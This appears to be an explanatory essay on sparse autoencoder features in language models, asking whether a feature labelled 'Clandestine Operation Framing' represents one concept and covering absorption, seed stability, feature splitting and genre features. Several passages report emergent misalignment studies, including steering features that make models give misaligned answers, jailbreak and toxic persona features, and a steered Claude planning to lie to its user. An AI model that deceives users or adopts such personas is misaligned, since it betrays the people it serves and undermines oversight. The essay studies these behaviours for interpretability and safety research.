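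Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy model with four concepts and four features, so it can occur even when there is a feature for every concept. They then found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, so widening a dictionary to reduce hedging tends to increase absorption. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main feature doesn't activate at all and one other feature clearly activates in its place.

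Their results also complicate the advice on L0. First-letter features in the Gemma Scope dictionaries were cleanest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, well below 200. The paper warns against treating these values as optimal because results varied by letter. A dictionary could be sparse enough to blend some concepts and still represent others well.

Absorption can make a broad feature look mixed. For example, a dictionary might have a general feature for covert missions and specific features for bank robberies, hostage rescues and spy stories. If the specific features fired in place of the general one on their own cases, the general feature might fire only on a jewel theft in a romance novel and a reconnaissance patrol in a military history. The examples that would make the common concept obvious would be missing. The specific features would look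 simpler than they are, because each would also represent part of the general concept.

Several methods try to reduce absorption. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) penalises features with similar directions for firing together, and reports less absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports a similar reduction from disrupting co-occurrence patterns in the training text. An older design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by itself, which encourages general features that fire on every case they should cover. But that first part is in effect a narrow dictionary, so it hedges more. *HiPACE* (2026) notes that the earlier work it reviews doesn't predict when absorption becomes the most efficient way to represent a concept.

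Absorption probably isn't the only cause of holes. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examined features that stop firing when an added adjective makes a prompt more specific. Interference was too small to explain the losses. If absorption were the main cause, Matryoshka autoencoders should have lost features at a noticeably different rate from other designs, but they didn't.

### Would another training run find the same feature?

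A number called the *seed* determines an autoencoder's random starting weights. If the autoencoder's features were the model's own concepts, changing the seed shouldn't change them much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the seed and matched their features one to one. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had an overlap of at least 0.7 with the same counterpart. For autoencoders with about 32,000 features trained on Pythia-160M, 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% for autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. When they used nine seeds on the smaller model, about 35% of features still appeared in only one autoencoder.

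Many of the features without a match in the other dictionary still made sense. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well, yet the closest feature in the other dictionary was almost unrelated. A sensible description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects the only natural way to divide up the model's activations.

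Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the test with 96 seeds on GPT-2. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but many features reappeared almost every time and a smaller group almost never did. The study isn't directly comparable with the earlier one because it used a different model and a smaller dictionary, and compared only decoder directions. The type of autoencoder also made a large difference, as the figures below show for dictionaries of 16,384 features at similar sparsity. In these figures, "stable" features reappeared in at least 95% of runs and "unstable" ones in at most 5%.

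| Autoencoder | Average features active | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK (keeps the 64 strongest features) | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Unstable features fired less often than stable ones, and their descriptions mentioned word fragments more than three times as often. Removing the unstable features did little damage to the model's predictions. A feature for covert operations sounds more like a stable one, but these differences are only tendencies.

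As a group, the unstable features occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they were not random noise. Each run divided that region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with 100 concepts, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time. Features for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane was recognisable from run to run.

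Different dictionaries can fit the same data. For example, a concept with direction v can be represented by two features tilted 60° away from it on opposite sides, with directions 0.5v + 0.87u and 0.5v − 0.87u, where u is at right angles to v. When both fire equally, the u parts cancel and the sum is v. A second dictionary could use another such direction, u′, and reconstruct v just as well. If u and u′ are at right angles, no feature in one dictionary overlaps with any in the other by more than 0.25. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many TopK autoencoders can reconstruct such data perfectly, and that the overlap between two of them can be arbitrarily small.

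More training data helps only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiments, about 8% of features remained unstable after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of features closely matched. After 50 million, 29% did. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular feature would appear again. More data didn't consistently reduce absorption either.

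Training a second dictionary with a new seed is a useful test for a puzzling feature. If a romance-and-military feature failed to reappear, the pairing would probably be one arbitrary division among many. If it did reappear, the seed would not explain the pairing, but the feature could still mix concepts, because an overlap between the model's own directions could produce the same merger every time. Comparing feature 93143 with features in neighbouring layers' Gemma Scope dictionaries would be a weaker test, because all of those dictionaries started from the same seed, as Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team.

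### Could some of the mixing be useful?

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that some of this mixing encodes how concepts combine, whereas the explanations above all treat it as a defect in the model or the autoencoder. A surprise is happy at a birthday party but frightening in a diagnosis, so a model needs to represent more than which concepts are present. On this view, a neuron that responds to both "late" and "party" might be computing something about the pair, such as "fashionable".

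To test this, Claflin trained an autoencoder with 50,000 features on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, together with a second component that used the feature activations to correct the reconstruction. Some corrections were weighted sums of single features, and others depended on products of pairs. The combined system had 41.3% less reconstruction error than the autoencoder alone and distorted the model's predicted word probabilities 51.6% less.

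Claflin had also experimented with an earlier version of the system, in which the second component began training only after the autoencoder was trained. Another autoencoder split that component's activations into 7,500 features. Claflin looked for a feature that combined formality and emotion, using sentences that were formal or informal and emotional or neutral. Changing the activation of one such feature affected the model's preference for formal and emotional words in a way that the separate effects of formality and emotion couldn't explain (F = 5.06, p = 0.027).

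The improvement in reconstruction is large, but most of it came from the weighted sums, which don't represent combinations of concepts. In the earlier version, the sums accounted for 95.5% of the correction, and Claflin acknowledges that a much larger autoencoder might learn some of the same patterns. In the combined system, the sums reduced the distortion in word probabilities by 50.9% without the products. The intervention on the earlier version is more direct evidence, but it involved a feature chosen from 7,500 for its sensitivity to these sentences, and a p-value of 0.027 is modest after such a search. The experiments make it plausible that models encode some combinations of concepts in this way, but they don't show that this is why features are mixed.

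The proposal also fits some pairings better than others. "Late" and "party" often appear in the same sentence, so representing their combination is useful to a model, but romance dialogue and military jargon rarely appear together. A unit that computed something about the two together should respond differently to a wartime love story than to either genre alone. Firing equally on separate romance and military passages is not evidence of such a computation.

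## Could fiction and covert operations share a single concept?

The best argument for a single concept is that keeping track of secret plans would help a language model predict text in both genres. Whether the plan belongs to an avenger in a novel or a commando unit in a field report, the model can better predict what comes next if it tracks who knows about the plan and how far it has progressed. A model could plausibly learn one representation of such plans and use it for both.

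### Secrecy, patience and betrayal

Templeton and colleagues found several features in Claude 3 Sonnet that seem to represent ideas of this kind, including one they labelled "secrecy or discreetness". The passages that activate it most strongly include a line of dialogue about a "black-ops response", a comment that someone could have given money to a synagogue under a pseudonym, and a complaint that secret laws or court orders can compel companies to act. These passages share few words, but all involve secrecy. When the team held the feature at five times its highest observed activation, Claude planned in its scratchpad how to lie to the user and keep a secret.

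Another of their features, for biding one's time, is closer to the pairing of revenge fiction and military text. In one example, someone who wants retribution keeps quiet for nearly ten years. In another, the speakers put up with a humiliation because their army is too weak to take something back. In a third, speakers who have just mentioned grenades decide to wait and locate a signal. "Waiting until the time is right to act" describes all three examples but not most other text.

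The same dictionaries contain features for betrayal, for traps and surprise attacks, for spying on someone, and for getting close to someone with an ulterior motive. All of these happen in love stories as well as in intelligence work.

The military lines in these examples read like film or television dialogue, which weakens the evidence. The examples show that one feature can fire on revenge plots and war plots, but both may be fiction. The secrecy feature fires on non-fiction, such as the comment about secret laws, but its only published military line is also dialogue.

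A feature for software backdoors gives better evidence that a feature can respond to the same idea in very different material. It fires on written discussion of backdoors, and also on pictures of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders and jewellery with a USB drive inside, even though the team trained the autoencoder only on text. Pictures and text share no vocabulary or prose style, so the feature is most likely responding to the idea of hidden access. But the researchers picked the pictures by hand, so these examples don't show how often the feature fires on pictures of other things.

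### Villains and sarcasm in a million web pages

Vetter and colleagues examined a much wider range of documents. They were studying *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Earlier work on GPT-4o had linked this to persona features, and they wanted to know what kind of text these features come from.

They used four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. For each model, they trained one copy on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and another on good advice about the same subject. Both copies then processed 44 prompts that tend to bring out bad behaviour. For every feature, the researchers calculated

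shift = mean activation in the harmful copy − mean activation in the good copy

The subtraction removes changes that come only from training on more text about a subject, such as medicine. From the 200 features with the largest increases in each subject, the researchers picked candidates by hand, mostly by looking for automatic labels about harm, manipulation, sarcasm, or *jailbreaks* (prompts that try to get a model to ignore its rules). This left 126 features across the four models.

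Next, they added each feature's direction to the activations of a well-behaved model and asked it eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. Of the 126 features, 25 counted as causing misalignment, which required that no more than 10% of the answers be incoherent. The strongest, a Gemma 3 feature for a harmful jailbreak persona, made 62% of the answers misaligned. Randomly chosen features from the same pool had almost no effect.

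The researchers then ran 23 of these features over a million web pages, divided equally among 24 topics. For each feature, they ranked the pages by mean activation over all tokens and treated the top 1,000 as representative. Three patterns recurred.

- Some features fired on dark characters, often from role-play or from fan pages about fictional villains.
- Some fired on domination and control. Their pages included first-person accounts of abuse, and reports by vigilantes who presented the harm they did as self-defence.
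- Others followed a more abstract pattern. Sarcasm features fired on pages with widely varying topics and genres that had irony and mockery in common, and jailbreak features fired on pages about getting around restrictions.

Most of the top pages for the villain and domination features came from a few topics. The top pages for some of the sarcasm and jailbreak features were spread widely, with no topic supplying more than 10%. A perfectly even spread over 24 topics would give each about 4%.

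The sarcasm features are good evidence that a feature can be broad across genres because people who read the pages found the same mockery in them. The spread of topics alone wouldn't show this, since a feature that mixed a dozen unrelated concepts could have an equally wide spread, and one that mixed only romance and warfare could be as concentrated as a villain feature. The domination pages are more relevant here because they include both invented villains and accounts that their writers present as real.

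Ranking by mean activation also affects which genres appear at the top. Suppose a feature fires on 20 tokens with an activation of 10 on each. Its mean activation is 1 if those tokens are in a 200-token page, but only 0.04 if they are in a 5,000-token report. Short pages that keep to one subject will therefore tend to outrank long novels and reports.

As a check, Vetter and colleagues trained each model on its feature's top 1,000 pages. The feature's activation rose in 21 of 23 cases, so the ranking had found text relevant to the features. But training on the human-written pages did not produce much coherent misbehaviour, even after GPT-4o-mini had tidied them into answers. The highest rate was 4.6%, and about a third of the answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, the rate reached 10.4%, and fewer than 10% of the answers were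 incoherent. Similar subject matter had different effects in different forms, so a feature could be responding to more than the topic of a text.

### What the study found about feature 93143

Feature 93143, "Clandestine Operation Framing", was one of seven Gemma 2 features that caused misalignment. At the best steering strength, 30 of 240 answers (12.5%) were misaligned and 9.2% were incoherent. Without steering, the copies trained on good advice gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time.

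Vetter and colleagues also subtracted the direction from the harmful copies. They report that misaligned answers fell from 27.5% to 8.3% in the medical copy, from 16.7% to 3.3% in the legal one, and from 18.8% to 13.8% in the security one. However, the paper lists identical results, including the rates of incoherence, for a Llama feature that represents irreverent parody. One set of figures is probably a copying error, so this result is weak evidence.

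The output words that the feature promotes are mostly code fragments and give its label only a little support. On Neuronpedia, even "heist", with a score of 0.54, ranks below several of these fragments.

The study didn't test whether heists, assassinations and tactical operations form one concept for the model. The paper describes patterns among the top pages of the 23 features as a group and doesn't list the pages for this one. Steering showed that the direction affects behaviour, but a direction that mixed "crime" with "military operation" might have the same effect through its crime component alone. The label can't show whether this is one concept either, since the researchers used labels to decide which features to study.

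The passages on the feature's Neuronpedia page come from a version of the Pile, a large text collection, with the copyrighted parts removed, so they probably include few recent novels. A feature that fired on modern romance fiction might have no romance among its top examples, and a labelling model would then have no basis for mentioning the genre.

A neighbouring feature in the same dictionary, 42162 ("Deceptive Entrapment Tactics"), covers disguises, bait and luring a target under false pretences. If its label and that of feature 93143 are roughly right, the dictionary separates deceiving a victim from carrying out a secret mission, although heist and spy stories usually contain both. "Deception" would then be a poor description of feature 93143, even though it fits most of what the labels list.

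### What a single concept has to predict

Some phrase will fit almost any list of texts, so a name is evidence of a single concept only if it correctly predicts where the feature fires in text not used to choose the name. It must also predict where the feature does not fire, including on passages that resemble the ones that activate it.

Templeton and colleagues tested one feature in this way. It fired on a misspelt variable name in a Python program, so it might have represented Python errors, typing mistakes, or errors in code generally. A feature for Python errors should not fire on other languages, but this one fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme. A feature for typing mistakes should fire on misspelt English prose, and this one didn't. It also fired on division by zero, which involves no misspelling. Only "errors in code" correctly predicted all of these results.

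Similar predictions are possible for the concepts that fiction and covert operations might share. The table shows whether a feature for each concept should fire on each of five invented passages.

| Passage | Secrecy | Planned mission | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lovers hide an affair | Yes | No | No |
| An army announces an attack and carries it out | No | Yes | No |
| A man punches a stranger who has just insulted him | No | No | Yes |
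| A crew plans a robbery and empties a vault at night | Yes | Yes | No |
| Commandos secretly raid a camp to avenge an ambush | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The labels of feature 93143 mostly list things like the last two passages, where secrecy and a planned mission lead to the same prediction. More heists and raids wouldn't help to choose between these two explanations. The hidden affair and the announced attack would help, because a feature for "secret missions" should not fire on either. A feature that merely combines heists and military raids might also fire on the last two passages, but it should be less likely to fire on a secret plan in another kind of text, such as a business report about a covert takeover.

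Labels should also be tested on text where the feature doesn't fire, because a very general label can otherwise score too well. To check their labels, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to rate about 1,000 activations of each of several features on a four-point scale. The lowest rating meant that the label was irrelevant to the text, and the highest that it cleanly identified the text. This measures *specificity*, or whether the concept is present when the feature fires. Broadening a label can only raise its score, since a broader label fits more of the activating text. For example, "human activity" would score better than "heists" for a feature that fires on heists and raids.

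The missing half is *sensitivity*, or whether the feature fires when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found this much harder to measure, partly because unbiased examples of an abstract concept are difficult to generate. They also acknowledge having no rigorous way to evaluate whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations. A label that passes both tests would be a good summary of when a feature fires, but the model might still use the feature for something narrower.

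### When one feature becomes several

The number of concepts a feature appears to represent also depends on the size of its dictionary. In *feature splitting*, a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several more specific ones. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their dictionary of about one million features, two in the four-million dictionary, and eleven in the 34-million dictionary. A larger dictionary for Gemma 2 might likewise have separate features for heists, assassinations and raids.

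Such a split wouldn't show that the original feature was mixed. San Francisco is a single concept by any ordinary standard, yet a large dictionary can represent its bridge, prison island and area code separately.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) studied splitting by moving features between dictionaries. It tested whether autoencoders find *canonical* units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down further. The experiments used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and two Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

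They first added one feature at a time from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. A better reconstruction meant the feature supplied information the smaller dictionary had missed, and a worse one meant the smaller dictionary now represented the same thing twice. In GPT-2, features whose directions overlapped by less than 0.7 with everything in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction, so the researchers counted these as new. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 were new compared with a dictionary half the size. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart in the smaller dictionary had an overlap of about 0.3.

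The remaining features counted as versions of old ones, but this category can include unrelated concepts. Suppose the directions for romance dialogue and military jargon are at right angles, and a small dictionary has a single feature halfway between them. That feature has a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each direction. If a larger dictionary gives each concept its own feature, both new features just pass the 0.7 threshold and would count as refinements of the old one, as features for two San Francisco landmarks might.

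The overlap between the new features is a better clue. Templeton and colleagues found that the features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park, lie close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. If two unrelated concepts had merely happened to share one feature, they would be less likely to lie close together once separated. Overlap doesn't prove a common meaning, though, because a model can also give overlapping directions to words that merely appear in the same texts.

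A rough calculation suggests that the dictionary containing feature 93143 has enough room to represent the feature's parts separately. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary is more likely than not to have a feature for a concept if the concept's frequency is at least about one divided by the number of working features. With 131,072 features, the threshold is about one in 131,000. Feature 93143 fires on one token in 730, about 180 times as often. Even if assassinations accounted for only a tenth of its firings, they would occur at about 18 times the threshold. The rule comes from a different model and was found using named things such as chemical elements and cities, so it may not apply well here. But if it is roughly right, a shortage of features doesn't explain why heists and tactical operations share a feature, and a real connection between them becomes more likely. The dictionary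 could contain separate features for them as well.

### Einstein and the capital E

A larger dictionary can also combine concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, so a blue square activates two features. A nine-feature dictionary can have one for every combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty is lower in the second case, although "blue square" adds no information to "blue" and "square".

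To find such combinations, they trained a *meta-autoencoder*, a second sparse autoencoder whose input is the directions of another autoencoder's features. It had to rebuild each of 49,152 directions from a dictionary of 2,304 simpler ones, using about four at a time. The results often made sense:

| Original feature | Parts that the meta-autoencoder found |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, words that start with a capital E |
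| Rugby | Sports, words that start with R, Ireland, sports leagues |
| Android, the operating system | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

In a wider test, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it which of five features the parts belonged to. It was right for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% for random guessing. The parts also resembled the features of ordinary small dictionaries. Replacing each part with the most similar feature from a small dictionary made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

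This is fairly strong evidence that many features have identifiable parts, but the parts are far from a full account of them. The meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The four wrong answers in the matching test were random features, most of them probably about something else, so a vague description could often be enough to pick the right answer. Leask and colleagues also note that they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

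The Einstein result shows why a feature can have parts without being mixed. Einstein was a scientist, famous, and German. A feature that fires only when these parts occur together represents a single, specific thing, whereas a mixed feature fires when *either* of two unrelated concepts is present. The meta-autoencoder can't distinguish the two cases because its only input is the feature's direction, and the same direction could belong to either kind of feature.

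Suppose a model represents secrecy and planned missions with perpendicular unit vectors u and v. A feature has the direction (u + v)/√2, and its encoder measures activations along that direction. Secrecy or a mission alone gives a score of 0.71, and the two together give 1.41.

| Threshold | Secrecy only | Mission only | Both | What the feature represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Silent | Silent | Fires | Secret missions |
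| 0.5 | Fires | Fires | Fires | Secrecy or missions |

With the higher threshold, the feature has one narrow meaning. With the lower one, it fires on hidden love affairs and on openly announced invasions, though its strongest examples are still secret missions. A meta-autoencoder would find the same two parts, secrecy and military action, in both cases. So even if it broke feature 93143 into "crime", "military" and "secrecy", the feature could still be a single concept. The only way to tell would be to check whether it fires on text that lacks one of those parts.

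### "A", or "A or B"?

Philosophers have long had a similar difficulty with thoughts. On a simple causal theory of meaning, a mental state means whatever causes it. Horses cause people to think "horse", but a cow on a dark night can cause the same thought. The theory then implies that the thought means "horse or cow on a dark night". Someone who saw such a cow and thought "horse" would not be making an error, because the thought would be true of the cow as well. This is the *disjunction problem*, which Jerry Fodor made central to debates about mental content in the 1980s.

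A feature that fires on heists and military raids can be interpreted in at least three ways. It might mean "heist", with raids as false alarms, or "heist or raid", or a broader concept that includes both, such as "covert operation". Even a complete list of the texts that activate the feature wouldn't show which interpretation is right, because all three are compatible with it.

In a real example, Templeton and colleagues' transit feature activates strongly on bridges, tunnels and trains, but some of its weak activations are on mechanical instructions about which holes to use for particular parts. These could be errors caused by interference from other features. Alternatively, the feature might represent something more abstract, such as passing through or across things, and "transit infrastructure" might be slightly the wrong label. The team mentions both kinds of explanation for weak activations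 in general, and adds that a weak activation may reflect the model's lower confidence that the concept is present.

Fodor's own solution relied on one causal link depending on another. Cows cause "horse" thoughts only because horses do. If horses stopped causing them, cows would stop too, but if cows stopped, horses would still cause them. Applied to features, this suggests changing a model so that heists no longer activate the feature, and separately so that raids no longer do, and checking each time whether the other still activates it.

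- If removing the response to heists also removes the response to raids, but not the other way round, the feature means "heist" and raids are false alarms.
- If each response survives without the other, "heist or raid" is the better reading.
- If neither survives without the other, the two probably depend on a common concept.

The experiment would be hard to do well, because a change that removes the response to heists might damage much else in the model. Still, it makes the choice between the readings depend on how the model works, not only on which label sounds best.

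Other philosophers hold that a state means what it has the function of indicating, just as a broken fuel gauge still has the function of indicating fuel. This is harder to apply to a sparse autoencoder, because training gives its features the function of reconstructing activations, and a merged feature for heists and raids may do that well. Any function that could settle the feature's meaning would have to come from how the rest of the language model uses the feature's direction.

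### Are features the parts of meaning at all?

The search for a single concept assumes that each feature stands for one. Researchers often treat a dictionary of features as a list of basic components, so that the model's representation of "king" might consist of *royal*, *masculine* and *leader*. Grindrod (2026) argues against this picture in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* and defends a form of *holism*, the view that a word in a language model gets its meaning from its relations to other words, especially from which words are close to it.

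Adding features together rebuilds the model's activations, but this doesn't by itself show that features are units of meaning. Grindrod uses an analogy to answer the argument that activations must consist of the features that rebuild them. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten columns. Many columns will be identical, so a person could rebuild many words from a smaller stock of strips. That person could learn something about the font and layout from the strips, but nothing about what the words mean. The features' apparent interpretability is better evidence, but Grindrod finds that it doesn't support the view that features are basic ingredients.

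One example is the word "growing" in the opening of *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator finds himself growing grim about the mouth. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, four features contribute noticeably. They respond to forms of "grow", to words ending in "-ing", to words that tend to precede "me" or "myself", and to verbs connected with the body. The first is by far the strongest and captures nearly all of the word's meaning. The others mostly describe its form and context.

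Grindrod relates this to an older objection of Fodor's, the *residuum problem*. If the meaning of "red" consists of *colour* plus something else, we should be able to remove *colour* and keep the rest. But the remainder must still pick out red things, which are all coloured, so *colour* was never a separate part. Similarly, if one part of "clandestine operation" is *operation*, the remainder would have to be a way of being clandestine that only operations can have. Features make the problem worse because their activations come in degrees, and it is unclear what a *royal* feature active at half strength would mean. Grindrod leaves the problem open.

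Many features are also too specific to be basic. A random sample from a Gemma 2 2B dictionary includes one for military campaigns and territorial control, one for family relationships and the emotions tied to them, and one for video compression standards. Grindrod concludes that features are better understood as units on the same level as words, each with its own place in the network of similar meanings.

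The argument is persuasive against the view that a dictionary lists the basic units of meaning. It supports holism less strongly, since a feature could represent a complex concept without getting its meaning from its neighbours. But it removes one reason to expect every feature to match a concept people already have a word for. A feature for secret missions could be real and useful to the model without being basic.

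Holism also implies that some parts of the space shouldn't contain a meaningful feature. Grindrod, for example, doesn't expect to find one halfway between salt and air-conditioning systems. An autoencoder can still learn a direction halfway between two concepts if that lowers its error, whether or not the direction means anything. Covert operations are a plausible concept between heists and commando raids, but there is no obvious concept between romance dialogue and military jargon when neither involves anything secret or planned.

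The features nearest to a puzzling one can provide some evidence. If feature 93143's neighbours were burglary, espionage and ambushes, that would suggest a single concept more strongly than if they formed two separate groups, one about crime fiction and one about military equipment. But closeness can mislead. Templeton and colleagues found vaccines and diseases near their immunology feature and, somewhat farther away, a cluster for legal and social immunity. The two kinds of immunity share a word and a loose idea of protection, and closeness alone doesn't show whether the word or the idea brought the features together.

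## How does the kind of text affect when a feature fires and what it seems to mean?

A covert raid can appear in a thriller, a memoir, a news story or an official report. These are different *genres*, kinds of writing that readers recognise by their purpose, form and vocabulary. A feature that fires on the thriller and the memoir may be responding to the raid, to the way both texts tell a story, or to the combination. The person studying it may also have looked only at thrillers and memoirs, and so not know whether it fires on other genres.

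Varying a passage's subject separately from its style can distinguish these cases. The table shows when three hypothetical features would fire.

| Passage | Feature for storytelling | Feature for secret missions, but only in stories | Feature for secret missions in any text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret raid, told as a story | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| A secret raid, in a terse official report | Silent | Silent | Fires |
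| A bicycle repair, told as a story | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| A bicycle repair, in a manual | Silent | Silent | Silent |

Someone who examines only stories never sees the report or the manual, so they can't tell the two mission features apart and would probably label both "secret missions". If all the stories are about secret missions, they can't distinguish the storytelling feature from those two either.

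### Features that follow the manner of writing

The most direct evidence for storytelling features comes from Liu and colleagues, who used five-sentence passages from 18 genres. Eleven of the genres were narrative, including fairy tales, contemporary novels, memoirs, biographies and histories. The rest included legal contracts, scientific abstracts, book reviews and US Supreme Court decisions. Each passage had scores from 1 to 5 on three scales:

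- *agency*, or how far the passage centres on one or two characters who act and experience things
- *event sequencing*, or how clearly one event follows another
- *world building*, or how easily a reader can imagine being there.

The average of the three is the passage's *narrativity*. Human annotators scored 394 passages, and three language models scored another 13,530.

For each feature, the researchers averaged the activation over all the tokens in a passage. They kept the features whose average had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity on the machine-scored passages. (A rank correlation of 1 means that the two always rise together.) Then they *ablated* the selected features, setting them all to zero at once, and measured how much worse the model predicted each human-scored passage. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of features, each the same size as the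 selected set.

| Model | Features selected | Correlation between narrativity and damage to prediction | Same correlation for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 695 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,529 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,211 | 0.84 | 0.04 |

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the features were selected for firing more on narrative text. Ablating them removes more from the model's activations on stories than on contracts, so we should expect some extra harm to its performance on stories.

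The effect on the models' writing is more convincing. Liu and colleagues gave Gemma and Llama pairs of prompts, one asking for a story and the other for an explanation about the same topic. Ablating the selected features lowered the output's agency score by 1.86 points in Gemma and 1.53 in Llama, compared with 0.36 and 0.06 for random sets of features. Scores for event sequencing and world building also fell by more than a point in both models. With only the features most closely tied to agency ablated, Llama answered a request for a story about repairing a bicycle with general advice on bicycle repair.

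The ablation also made both models worse at choosing the right ending for a short English story. The drop was larger than for random sets, by 9.1 percentage points in Gemma and 6.4 in Llama. There was no such extra drop on a test of elementary science questions, so the features seem to matter more for stories than for reasoning in general.

Histories and memoirs counted as narrative genres in this study. A storytelling feature could therefore fire on a romance novel and on a soldier's memoir of a covert raid, even if the two share no subject and little vocabulary. It should fire much less on an equipment list or a set of orders. This is a simple explanation for a feature that fires on both fiction and military text, because it doesn't require the texts to share a concept such as secrecy or the feature to mix unrelated concepts.

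The researchers ablated features in large sets, so the study doesn't show that any single feature detects storytelling. The automatic labels help only a little. About 10% of them contain the word "narrative" and 11% contain "character". A classifier given only the labels predicted which of the three scales a feature followed most closely with an F1 score of 0.53 to 0.58, compared with 0.33 for chance. One Gemma feature correlated at 0.86 with narrativity, but its label was about punctuation and sentence endings.

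A feature that correlates with narrativity could still be correctly labelled "full stops". Suppose it has an activation of 10 on every full stop and 0 on every other token. Its average activation is 0.83 in a passage with 12-token sentences, but 0.33 in one with 30-token sentences. If stories have shorter sentences than contracts and scientific abstracts, the feature will correlate with narrativity even though it only detects full stops. Alternatively, the model may store information about a sentence at its end, in which case the label describes where the feature fires but not what it represents. Comparing the feature's activations on full stops in stories and in other text would help to distinguish these two explanations.

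### Fiction and sarcasm in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also found features for manner of writing, though they weren't looking for them. Their paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, investigated emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features and selected the 1,000 whose activation rose most after the model was trained on bad advice. They then steered the model with each one to find the ten that most strongly controlled its misbehaviour.

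Five of the ten have labels that mention fiction or narrative:

- sarcasm in fiction, including fan fiction and comic banter
- conflict in fiction, also mostly fan fiction
- miscellaneous fiction and narration
- understatement in fictional narratives
- first-person narrative, including reflective prose and dialogue.

Most of the other features also represent a tone, such as sarcastic advice, satire in reported speech and scathing reviews. The strongest of the ten, which the researchers called "toxic persona", fires on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. The sarcasm features resemble those that Vetter and colleagues found in smaller open models.

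Wang and colleagues chose these features for their effect on misbehaviour, so we can't infer much from them about how common genre features are. The features do show that a large dictionary can have several features for closely related writing styles. The directions of the persona and sarcasm features overlapped much more than those of random features, but they weren't the same.

Many of the ten appear to be *context features*, which respond to a property of a long stretch of text. The individual words they fire on often have no obvious connection to that property. In a sarcastic passage, for example, those words needn't be sarcastic themselves. Labelling methods can miss the property if they show a language model only a couple of dozen tokens around the strongest activation. An extract that short may show that the text describes a heist, but not that the whole document is a parody.

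The output words a feature promotes can also mislead. The toxic persona feature promotes words such as "killing", "attackers", "executions" and "assault", and the sarcastic advice feature promotes words such as "mission" and "missions". Someone who relied on these lists might connect both features with military operations, but the passages that activate them most suggest otherwise.

### Is it the story or the request for one?

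A feature that appears to detect a genre may instead detect an instruction to write in it. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma 3 4B's features when the model answered as its usual assistant self, played an assigned character such as a janitor or a dog, or wrote a story. They varied the wording of the instruction, for instance by changing "You are" to "Respond as", and removed features that depended on it.

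For stories, they also tried leaving out the instruction and giving the model the opening of a story to continue. About 60% of the features that had seemed exclusive to stories failed this test. Those features depended on the request for a story or on the start of one.

Two features in layer 9 show the difference. The figures are the percentages of samples in which each feature fired at least once.

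| Setting | Feature 4360 | Feature 133 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual assistant | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| Assigned characters | 90.8–100% | 45–100% |
| Story on request | 100% | 100% |
| Continuing a story, with no request | 20.5% | 100% |

Feature 4360 mostly marks the start of a requested performance. Feature 133 is a better candidate for a feature of storytelling itself, and it stays active through long stretches of a character's speech. Danilov and colleagues found this difference by including stories continued without a request. If they had compared only requested stories with ordinary answers, both features would have looked like storytelling features.

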